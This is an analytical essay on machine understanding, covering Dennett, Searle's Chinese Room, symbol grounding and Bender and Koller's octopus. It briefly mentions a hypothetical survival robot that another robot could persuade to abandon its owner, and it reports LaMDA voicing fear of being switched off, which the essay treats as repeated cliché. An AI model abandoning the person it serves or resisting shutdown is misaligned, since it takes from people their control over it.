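Dennett's fullest short statement on the subject is "What Can We Do?", an essay that Wired adapted in February 2019 as *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*. In it he says that current AI is "parasitic on human intelligence". It takes in whatever people have produced and extracts the patterns, including some of our worst habits. He says these machines do not yet have the goals, the strategies or the capacity for self-criticism and innovation that would let them get beyond their databases by thinking about their own thinking. In his view they are not agents at all, because they cannot be "moved by reasons" (a phrase he takes from Kant) that someone presents to them.

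On Dennett's own account, people are "parasitic" in much the same way as learning machines. Nearly all of a person's thinking tools, from words to long division, came from somebody else. A student who learns calculus from a textbook has extracted a pattern from what human creators produced, but that doesn't count against her understanding of calculus. If there is a difference, it must lie in what she can do with calculus afterwards, such as noticing a gap in one of the textbook's proofs. So Dennett's argument depends much more on the list of abilities the machines lack than on where their material came from.

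Dennett's slogan was that we should make tools, not colleagues. A colleague can be a co-author and take moral responsibility for a decision. He once asked students at Tufts for the specifications of a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thought the difficulty was that robots are too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Locking one up would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if someone had a copy of its software. He compared this with people who could back themselves up every week, so that they could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and wake on Sunday from Friday's backup with no memory of the fall.

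This argument is about responsibility and has little to do with comprehension. A person whose mind was somehow backed up every week would still understand contracts. Dennett said the puzzle wasn't about getting the robot to understand the clauses.

Much of what Dennett said about colleagues was also advice. He thought artificial conscious agents were possible but not worth making, like a bridge across the Atlantic. According to Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, he thought that installing consciousness in a robot would only make it more anxious. Chalmers doubted that anyone would follow the advice. He said that navigation software first showed drivers a route, and then Tesla added a button that let the car follow it. He expected armies and financial firms to have even stronger reasons to remove people from decision-making. Dennett replied that if Chalmers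 was right, "we're in for a very bad future indeed."

### Four missing abilities and how to test for them

Dennett listed goals, self-criticism, reflection and responsiveness to reasons in a few lines, without saying how to test a machine for them. Each suggests a test, but someone has to define the terms first.

A system's goals can usefully be called its own if they persist and organise what it does, even if they came from elsewhere. Human beings got their goals from natural selection and other people. A tester could put an obstacle in the system's way, or change its instructions, and see whether it still pursues the same end by other means. A car's navigation system does something a little like this when it finds a new route after a missed turn, but it drops the old destination as soon as the driver enters another. Chalmers preferred a looser definition of autonomy, which a machine could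 easily meet without meeting Dennett's, since it requires only a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them.

To test for self-criticism, a researcher could show a system some of its own right and wrong answers, unlabelled, and measure how often it corrects the wrong ones and how often it leaves the right ones alone. Both measurements are needed because a system that changes its answer whenever somebody asks "Are you sure?" will correct many mistakes without criticising anything. Dennett also wanted the criticism to lead to something new, which is harder to check because the researcher has to know what was in the training data.

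Dennett discussed reflection in the Brooklyn debate, after Brockman read out a question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell asked whether there was a middle ground between conscious entities and mere tools, such as an extremely competent program that had explicit goals but was not conscious. Dennett agreed that there could be very intelligent systems like this. He said the special feature of human consciousness was the ability to examine one's own inner states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. He thought no other animal could do this.

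For a machine, the obvious test is to compare its report of how it reached an answer with what researchers can measure inside it. If they alter the inner state, the report should change to match. A fluent report isn't enough, because the training text is full of people explaining how they think. But it would be unfair to demand perfect reports. In *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, Dennett told the philosopher Henry Shevlin that he gets access to himself in the same way he gets access to another person, by asking questions and seeing what he says.

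Responsiveness to reasons is the condition closest to the rest of Dennett's philosophy. The cuckoo chick acts in accordance with a reason when it pushes the eggs out of the nest, but no argument could make it stop. A tester could give a system good and bad arguments for changing course, matched for length and tone, and see whether only the good ones worked. The tester could also remove the reason the system gave for its behaviour and see whether the behaviour changed. Someone who carries an umbrella because of the forecast will leave it at home when the forecast changes. If a system's behaviour stays the same when its stated reason no longer applies, that reason probably didn't cause the behaviour.

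Dennett offered these four features to distinguish an agent from a tool, and they may not all be necessary for comprehension. Goals seem the least necessary, since a translator with no ambitions at all might still understand French. Responsiveness to reasons and self-criticism are better candidates, because comprehension includes grasping why something works, and a system that can't tell a good reason from a bad one can hardly do that. Reflection is somewhere in between, since a small child understands a good deal before she can examine her own thinking.

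All four also come in degrees, so it is odd that Dennett, a gradualist, wrote that the machines were not agents *at all*. He was willing to say that a chess program "sorta" understands that its queen is in danger. By the same standard, a program that changes its move when the position changes is sorta responsive to reasons, though only to reasons about chess.

### A language model trained on Dennett

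While Dennett was making these arguments, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained a language model to imitate him. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), they took GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and trained it further on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four responses to each from the model without picking out the best ones. Judges then had to identify Dennett's answer among the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

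There were 425 judges in three groups. The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked the right answer 51% of the time, although Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted 80%. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary research participants, who had to find the answer by "an actual human philosopher", did little better than chance.

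The experts' score of 51% is compatible with most of the machine's answers being recognisably wrong, as long as one in each set was hard to tell from Dennett's. An expert who could always reject three of the four machine answers, but had to toss a coin between the fourth and Dennett's, would score 50%. The result therefore doesn't mean that the typical machine answer fooled half the experts. The experts also scored well above chance, which means that the answers differed in ways a knowledgeable reader could detect.

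The experiment also wasn't a Turing test, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues note. In that test, the judge can talk to the machine. These judges read five short answers to each question and couldn't ask what followed from an answer or how the writer would deal with an obvious objection. Philosophers mostly rely on such follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands Dennett, because students who have only picked up his phrasing tend to answer the first question well and struggle with the next.

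Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not think that their model had philosophical beliefs. Their experiment can't settle the question, because it measured how well people could tell the model's answers from Dennett's. On an ability account, sounding like Dennett for a paragraph is a real but narrow ability, and it is little evidence of whether the model could use his ideas on a new problem. On an inner-structure account, the scores are weaker evidence still, since nobody looked at how the model produced its answers. GPT-3 is now an old model, and a similar test of a current one might well come out differently.

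One of the ten questions was whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett answered that people had already built digital boxes of truths that could generate more truths, but that these machines had no beliefs because they were not autonomous agents and could not act on those truths. He joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to have a baby, which fits his view that people are robots. His answer makes belief depend on being able to act. Readers might have expected a less demanding condition, since he had long said that we may attribute beliefs to a chess computer.

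### Counterfeit people

Dennett was much more alarmed in his May 2023 Atlantic essay, "The Problem with Counterfeit People", than in anything he had written about AI before. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes long passages from it. He wrote that anybody could now make fake people who would pass for real ones online, and called these "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He feared they would destroy the trust on which democracy depends, and pointed out that, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce.

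Dennett wanted governments to outlaw making counterfeit people and passing them along. He proposed that developers build a watermark into whatever their systems produced, similar to the pattern on most banknotes that helps copying machines detect forgeries. Phones and computers would warn the user when they found the watermark, and anyone who removed it would face severe penalties. Companies would also be liable for misuse of their products.

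According to Dennett, the danger comes from the intentional stance, because people automatically treat anything that talks sensibly as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), Dennett calls this inclination "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

Dennett had seen how easily a machine can seem alive. In the 1990s he worked on Cog, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose eyes followed people across the room. He once took a teaching assistant to see it. Its arm wasn't yet attached to the shoulder, so somebody had clamped it to a bench. When she shook the hand, the arm's springy joints and smooth movement were enough to make her scream "It's alive!"

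### The charge of inconsistency

Many readers thought Dennett's own views gave him no right to call a chatbot a counterfeit person. For decades he had said that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer works. One commenter on the Daily Nous post imagined a reader of Dennett's earlier books replying that it is *useful* to treat counterfeit people as real. Another complained that Dennett had offered a single criterion for forty years, was suddenly separating real cases from fake ones, and owed everyone an explanation of the difference.

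A related complaint draws on Dennett's view of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious people but have no inner experience. Dennett thought the idea was incoherent. He argued that if a zombie does not differ from a conscious person in what it does or how it works, there is nothing it could lack. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* (2023), a blog post that takes its title from one of Dennett's papers against zombies, asks how he could then regard language models as fakes that only seem to be people. It also asks when an improving chatbot would stop being a counterfeit and become a "zombie", which for Dennett would make it conscious.

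The zombie complaint is easier to answer. Dennett's argument applies to a being that matches a person in how it works inside and in everything it does, including how it would behave under any amount of questioning. A chatbot that keeps up a conversation for ten minutes falls far short of this. It is consistent to say that a perfect duplicate of a person would be conscious and that a rough imitation isn't. The question about the turning point is fair, but Dennett denied that there were sharp turning points anywhere in the history of minds, so he had no special difficulty with it here.

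The complaint about the intentional stance needs a different answer, which Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's, helps to supply. In 1971 Dennett wrote that whatever else a person might be, he is an intentional system, meaning something that the intentional stance works on. But an intentional system need not be a person, because being a person is also a moral and legal status. A chess computer is easy to predict in terms of beliefs and desires, yet nobody thinks it should be able to sign a contract. One of the commenters made the same point more bluntly, saying that Dennett's essay was about counterfeit people, not counterfeit intentional systems.

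Dennett seems to have allowed, at least implicitly, for beings that were conscious but were not persons. This interpretation comes from the blog post *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, which draws on correspondence with him. The only words of Dennett's that the post quotes from the exchange are "Yes, these are dangerous times."

This defence works for the Atlantic essay, but if "counterfeit" means only that the thing is not a person, then a counterfeit person could have beliefs and understand what it was saying. People who quote the essay against chatbots may not like that implication. Dennett's case for a ban would be just as strong if a counterfeit person did understand, because a swindler who understands his victims is more dangerous than one who doesn't.

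The defence also doesn't cover Dennett's denial, in the robot question, that smart machines had beliefs, because that denial was about belief and not personhood. He could defend it by saying that attributing beliefs to such machines stops yielding good predictions once the conversation gets long or strange, so the intentional stance doesn't work well enough on them. One commenter on Daily Nous said much the same about ChatGPT, that the stance is somewhat helpful but "gives out pretty quickly". That was reasonable in 2023, but it is a claim about how a particular machine behaves, and Dennett would have had to give it up for any machine on which the stance kept working.

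## The view that understanding requires contact with the world or experience

For Dennett, a machine would have beliefs if people could keep treating it as a believer however long they talked with it. Many philosophers think such a machine might still understand nothing, though they disagree about what it would lack. Some say its symbols would get their meaning only from the people who use it. Others say it would have no contact with the things it talks about, or no conscious experience. The best-known argument on this side is John Searle's Chinese Room.

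### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can tell that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could draw the same conclusion because they held general information about what happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI said that such a program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle (1980) tested these claims in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* by imagining that he did the program's job himself.

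Searle imagines that he, knowing no Chinese, is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching it to the first by the shapes of the symbols. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good, and he gets so quick at following them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well, but he understands only the English.

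The argument runs as follows:

1. The man in the room does everything with the Chinese symbols that a computer running the program would do.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough to make something understand Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
5. So the computer does not understand Chinese either.

These steps don't depend on how Schank's programs worked. Searle said that he could have any formal program and still understand nothing, which makes it hard to exempt language models on the ground that nobody writes their rules. In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi try to exempt them by agreeing with Searle about the room but arguing that its rulebook is too primitive to model the meanings of words, which they think a language model does. Searle could replace the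 rulebook with the model's weights and do the multiplications by hand. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so at one multiplication a second he would need more than 5,000 years for each token, and he would still not learn any Chinese. The time required does give some reason to distrust our intuitions about the case, since we imagine a man with a book and can't imagine 5,000 years of arithmetic for each token.

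Searle argues that a program handles symbols only by their shape. It has "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning it has rules for arranging symbols but no meanings for them. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", which has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. A road sign is about a bend in the road only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A driver's belief that there is a bend ahead has what philosophers call original intentionality, because it seems to be about the bend without anyone interpreting it. In Searle's view, people have original intentionality, and any intentionality a computer's symbols seem to have comes from its programmers and users.

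Searle thought that a machine could understand. Our brains are machines, he said, and an artificial one with the same causal powers would understand as we do. It might use a different chemistry, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But he argued that running the right program could never be enough. He did not say which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding, so his view gives no way to check whether a particular piece of hardware has them.

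Searle also had a reply to people like Dennett who think that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed that he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thought that some things, such as his car, his adding machine and a computer, clearly understand nothing. Dennett would have said that an adding machine "sorta" understands addition. Searle thought such talk was figurative, like saying that an automatic door knows when to open.

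### The systems reply and the robot reply

Searle presented the argument to several groups of AI researchers, who could not agree on what was wrong with it. The reply he heard at Berkeley was that the man does not understand Chinese but is only part of a system that does. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and even leave the room to work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system couldn't understand it either, because the system is part of the man. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach might understand something, since at some level of description it processes information.

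A defender of the systems reply can easily answer the stomach objection by saying that only some programs produce understanding, and that stomachs can't answer questions. The memorising step is a more serious objection, but it assumes that no part of the man can understand something he doesn't. Some parts do have abilities that their host lacks. For example, Windows can't open an old console's games directly, but a program that imitates the console can play them while running inside Windows. Similarly, the man might host something that understands Chinese.

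Searle considered a version of this idea in which the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the *man* knows about the Chinese symbols, and the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more than he does. Searle complained that his opponents simply insisted that the system must understand, and he was right that they had little evidence except its good answers. His example refutes the claim that producing good answers proves that the producer understands them, but it doesn't show that nothing in the room understands.

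Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera for eyes, and arms and legs that the program controls, so that it could walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle first pointed out that this reply gives up the claim that understanding is only a matter of manipulating symbols, since it adds causal connections to the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs. He doesn't know this, so he still understands only the rules for manipulating the symbols.

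According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the robot reply is in the spirit of causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because a chain of causes connects them. A supporter of such a theory can accept that the man inside the robot doesn't know what the symbols refer to. If hamburgers reliably cause a certain symbol to arrive from the camera, and that symbol makes the robot reach for the hamburger, this is a fact about the whole robot, and the man needs to know it no more than a nerve cell does. Searle's answer to the robot reply is therefore no stronger than his answer to the systems reply.

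Searle had to extend his argument when others proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The right Chinese answers come out, yet he thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together understood anything. He concluded that the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. If he was right, two systems could match at every step, down to the single synapse, and only one of them would understand. Some people find this obvious, but Dennett could not accept it because he thought that a brain's understanding comes from how its uncomprehending parts work together.

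### A coin machine and a survival robot

Dennett's main reply was to question whether people themselves have any original intentionality. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) began with a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he called Q, which loosely means "US quarter here now". A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, but this is a mistake only because the owners want quarters. Nothing in the machine itself makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

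Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued quarter-balboas that American mints had struck on the same metal blanks as US quarters, so a drinks machine cannot tell the two coins apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses the machine because it detects balboas, then Q means "balboa here now", and a US quarter becomes a kind of slug. The meaning of Q has changed without any change inside the machine. If the machine reached Panama by accident, Dennett thought Q would mean nothing on its first day there.

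Searle and Fodor could agree with all of this, because the machine is an artefact. They would say that people are different, and that when Jones looks out of his window and thinks he sees a horse, it is a plain fact that his thought is about a horse. Dennett imagines Jones moved to a planet that has no horses but has "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. He asks whether Jones, looking at one, wrongly thinks that it is a horse or rightly thinks that it is a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality say that this question must have an answer, even if nobody can find it. Dennett says that Jones is in the same position as the drinks machine, and that no deeper fact settles the matter.

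This won't persuade a reader who is sure about her own thoughts, so Dennett also told a story about a robot. You want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years, so you put it inside a giant robot that can look for fuel and move away from danger. You'll be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people have had the same idea, and their robots compete with yours for supplies, so it must also bargain, form alliances and learn from its errors. It may take up projects you never imagined, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon you.

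If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the intentionality of this robot's plans and decisions all comes from your wish to survive until 2401. Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines that natural selection has built for their genes, which cannot protect themselves. Our relation to our genes is then like the robot's relation to you, so if its intentionality is merely derived, ours is too. Dennett accepted this conclusion and said that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

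The comparison uses "derived" in two senses. A road sign gets its meaning from people who already mean something by it. Neither genes nor natural selection mean anything, so our thoughts can't have got their meaning in the same way. Dennett noticed this difference himself, and was pleased that the chain of derivation ends in something that represents nothing. But his opponents can describe the same facts by saying that evolution *produced* original intentionality in creatures that had none. Ruth Millikan, who thinks that most of nature's purposes are fairly definite, could defend a view of this kind.

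Dennett's robot story weakens the popular argument that a computer cannot have thoughts of its own because somebody made it for a purpose. Natural selection designed us too, and our thoughts are still our own. The story is a much weaker objection to Searle, who accepted that an artefact could think. He denied that running a program is enough for thought, and Dennett's robot presumably runs on a program.

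The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position between the two that is especially relevant to learned systems. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, but could not have it when it left the factory. Its makers give it its first functions, but if it then learns from its surroundings, its inner states may come to have functions that nobody assigned. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still getting its meaning, and the time afterwards, when it can be mistaken. Nothing marks the end of learning so sharply in animals, obviously, but many language models have something like this line, because developers train the weights and then fix them before the public uses the system.

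### The dictionary and the octopus

Searle asked what could make a symbol mean something to the system that uses it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into a more tractable question, which he called the symbol grounding problem. If you tried to learn Chinese as your first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, each string of shapes you looked up would lead only to more shapes, and you would never reach the things the words are about. Grounding is the connection between the words and those things.

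Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad's problem is narrower than Searle's. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, whether or not the system understood them. He was worried about older AI systems that worked with symbols and explicit rules, and he hoped combining these with neural networks would solve the problem. Language models are neural networks, and they use vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. But a vector that comes only from text seems to have no more connection to a coconut than a word in the dictionary does.

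Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the most influential version of this worry for language models (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They defined meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. M therefore consists of pairs (e, i), such as the words "Open the window!" and the speaker's intention to get a particular window opened. To understand e is to work out i. A system that learns only by predicting text sees a great many expressions and never an intention, so Bender and Koller argued that it cannot learn which goes with which, however much text it gets.

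Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything that A and B talk about, but it is good at spotting patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

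The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has nothing useful to say, and Bender and Koller say it would fail the Turing test at this point.

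The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail a sufficiently sensitive test of its behaviour. When Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Present-day chatbots do far better on requests like this. They were also trained on a great deal of text about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages, but Bender and Koller said that the amount of text made no difference. They thought that because people keep saying new things, an octopus that hadn't learned meanings would have to memorise infinitely many replies, but language models can handle new sentences without doing that.

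This does not refute the argument outright, because Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained purely on form, and chatbots learn from more than text prediction. Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the Java code on the website GitHub and then asking it to run a program, which they thought it could not do. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which state the result a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to recognise these tests would be partly grounded. By that standard, chatbots are partly grounded too, because developers train them with human rankings, which carry information about what people intend.

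The claim about meaning is harder to test. Bender and Koller discussed translation systems trained on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these systems ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. Someone who responds this way each time a machine succeeds can always keep the claim, but the claim then implies nothing about what machines can do.

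They also appealed to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learn a new word from someone who is attending to the same object as they are, but not from someone speaking from behind a screen. These findings are good evidence that human children need other people and shared attention to learn a language, but they are poor evidence about systems that learn in a different way from far more text than any child could hear.

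### How words and inner states might refer

One reply to the octopus comes from externalists, philosophers who hold that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. Externalists can likewise say that the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts because the octopus got the word from people who use it for coconuts, even if it couldn't pick one out of a pile.

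That seems right about the word, but it doesn't show that whatever produces the word understands it. The word "coconut" in a printed recipe also refers to coconuts, though the paper understands nothing. A parrot can repeat "elm" without talking about trees. Putnam, by contrast, intended to use the word as other English speakers do and would have let a botanist correct him. Facts about the linguistic community can't settle whether a language model does anything comparable, because that depends on the model.

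Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that the model's own inner states can be about things. They distinguish five senses of "grounding", including a link to perception and movement and the common ground that two speakers establish in conversation. They think the vector grounding problem is about referential grounding, which is whatever connects an inner state to the thing it represents. They draw on theories that explain representation in terms of causes and history. On these theories, a state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. The state gets this function from a past process that kept it because the information was useful.

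For a language model, training is that process. A model trained only to predict text has states that help with prediction, and one could say that their function concerns words rather than the world. But people may then rate the model's answers and mark down the false ones. If an inner state tracks which cities are in France, training on those ratings preserves it because it gets the cities' locations right, so its function then concerns France. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this further training gives some language models what they need for referential grounding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that they also allow that a model may achieve such grounding in limited domains without this training.

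A fair objection is that raters reward answers that *seem* true to them. If all the raters think that Geneva is in France, the model will learn to say so. Perhaps the state's function is to track what raters believe. The drinks machine raises the same problem, since its state could mean "quarter" or "quarter-or-slug", and Dennett would say that there need not be an answer. The objection has less force when training uses a check that doesn't depend on opinion, such as running a program to see whether it works.

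Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that any of these models understand language. They think grounded states may be an important step towards understanding but are unlikely to be enough for it. On a theory like theirs, the drinks machine has a state that is about quarters, but hardly anyone thinks it understands money. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what use grounding is if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that, if Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument works, critics can no longer say that a language model fails to understand "coconut" because nothing inside it could be about coconuts.

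### What cameras and tools change

Many current systems take in pictures and sound as well as text, and can search the web, run programs or control equipment. This matters a great deal for the octopus argument. One of Bender and Koller's tests was to show a system a photograph and ask how many dogs in it were jumping. They thought it unfair to ask this of a system that had never seen pictures and text together, and agreed that a system trained on both might learn some meaning. A system that can write Java, run it and read the error message gets what their imaginary model lacked, because the message depends on what the program did, regardless of what people have written about similar programs.

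Training on pictures would not persuade Searle, since the robot he imagined already had a camera. A picture reaches the network as numbers, just as text does, and he could do the arithmetic on those numbers without knowing that they came from a picture. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that pictures are enough, but for a different reason. Some systems learn to match images with captions, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" end up with similar vectors. This ties one kind of data to another, but it does not by itself give either the function of representing dogs. They conclude that neither training on images nor having a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

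Others think that a body, or at least a life, matters most. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that one can usually explain what a word means by describing how people use it. They reject Bender and Koller's sharp division between form and meaning. If text were mere form, they say, it would be a mystery how a system trained on text could produce new sentences that make sense. They argue that text already contains much of the meaning because it records how people use words. But it records only part of that use, since most of what happens when people use words to comfort a child or make sense of an illness is never written down.

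Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove shaped by the hands that have used it. Each speaker puts a living hand into the glove, which guides what the hand can do. When a language model writes, the glove moves with no hand inside. They argue that the patterns in human language explain the output better than any understanding in the machine would, though they do not claim that machines could never understand. In their best example, an engineer concluded that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient after its replies to him described a deep fear of being switched off. Computers in films have feared being switched off at least since HAL 9000 begged for its life in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so the simplest explanation is that the model was repeating a cliché.

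That explanation is convincing for LaMDA's professed fear, but less so for a system that finds the fault in a program nobody has seen before, where there is no cliché to repeat. Durt and colleagues would say that models recombine patterns in new ways, as an artist does in making a collage. But they would still need to explain how the system finds a combination that fixes the program. They also admit that a lot of human talk is mindless repetition. So, as with Dennett's complaint that AI is parasitic on human intelligence, the borrowing by itself doesn't show a lack of understanding. Their argument then depends on the system's lack of a speaker's lived experience.

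Giving a system cameras and tools does little to give it needs of its own. A robot that fetches coconuts has more contact with them than any text-trained model, but it doesn't get hungry, and little is at stake for it if it brings back the wrong fruit. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that nobody has direct access to the world. People reach it through their eyes, their nerves and what others tell them, and a language model reaches it through people, who act as its sense organs. This is a good reply to anyone who demands unmediated contact, but it doesn't address hunger, because a system doesn't become hungry, even indirectly, by reading about it.

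### Whether grasping a thought takes experience

Searle can tell from his own case, without inferring it from his test results, that he understands English and not Chinese. Much of the appeal of the Chinese Room comes from this. In an example from Galen Strawson, a French speaker and someone who knows no French listen to the same news bulletin in French. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences, and the difference seems to lie in the French speaker's grasp of what the newsreader is saying.

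Some philosophers, including David Bourget, conclude that grasping a thought is partly a matter of conscious experience. On this view, a person who lacks the experience can repeat a sentence and draw correct conclusions from it, as most of us do with sentences about the size of the Sun, and still not fully grasp what it means. Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* go further and hold that thoughts are about things because of what it is like to have them. If they are right, original intentionality depends on consciousness, and selection or training could not produce it without also producing experience.

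The claim that understanding requires conscious experience needs some care even for people. A woman who speaks French still understands French when she is asleep. A defender must therefore say that her standing ability counts as understanding because it gives her conscious thoughts when she is awake and listening. Durt and colleagues, who are skeptical of machine understanding, say that even when people are speaking, their words fall into place without conscious control as they follow a rough intention. If that is how fluent speech works, much of human competence with meaning operates outside awareness.

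The feeling of understanding is also a poor test of understanding. Many people are confident that they know how a zip works until they have to explain it step by step. A student can feel that a proof is clear while following it and be unable to reproduce it the next day, and someone who feels lost in an exam can get the answers right. These cases count less against Bourget's view, because the experience he has in mind is an awareness of the thought itself, and a person can have a sense of clarity without that awareness.

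Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that understanding does not need consciousness. They separate the structure of meaning from conscious access to it. In mathematics, a group is a set with an operation that obeys a few rules, such as the whole numbers with addition. After Évariste Galois introduced the idea in the nineteenth century, mathematicians spent generations finding consequences that nobody had thought of, so the structure was there without anyone being conscious of it. But a theorem in a closed textbook also has a structure that is there without anyone being conscious of it, and the textbook doesn't understand group theory. The example shows that *meaning* can exist without consciousness, much as Dennett's free-floating rationales do, but leaves open whether *understanding* can.

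To close the gap, they add that a system understands if it is sensitive to the structure of meaning. They say that a language model shows this sensitivity when it translates an unpublished poem, since it can't have found the translation in its training data. Someone who thinks that understanding is an ability will agree, but someone who thinks that it requires experience will say that they have described an impressive ability, not understanding. Part of their case comes from quantum cognition, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model how people combine concepts. They report that texts by people and by language models show similar quantum-like patterns. This is weak evidence that the models understood what they wrote, because they learned to write by imitating people.

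Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi make a stronger case when they discuss Mary, a scientist invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something. They say that she gains a new way of accessing what she already understood. That is plausible if the subject is how the eye responds to light, but if it is what red looks like, it seems more natural to say that she did not understand it before. The need for experience may therefore vary with the subject. It is strong for grief, pain and the taste of coconut, and much weaker for group theory or the rules of chess, which people could presumably grasp in very different ways, or with hardly any feeling.

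A person can find the Chinese Room persuasive without accepting Searle's link between understanding and consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that those who reject this link might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness. They could also hold that a robot might be conscious, as animals are, without understanding any language.

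If understanding requires conscious experience, finding out whether a machine understands is at least as hard as finding out whether it is conscious. Exam results could not settle the question, and a map of the machine's inner workings could do so only if we knew which workings give rise to experience. Theories of consciousness disagree about this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical organisation, and implies that an ordinary digital computer is not conscious whatever program it runs. A computer with the right program might be conscious under global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the way information is broadcast among the parts of a mind.

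Asking a language model whether it has experiences doesn't help establish whether it does, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Durt and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's experiences during the Covid pandemic. GPT-3 replied, as a human respondent might have, that it had been feeling more anxious, had been having intrusive thoughts about the virus, and had never experienced anything like this before.

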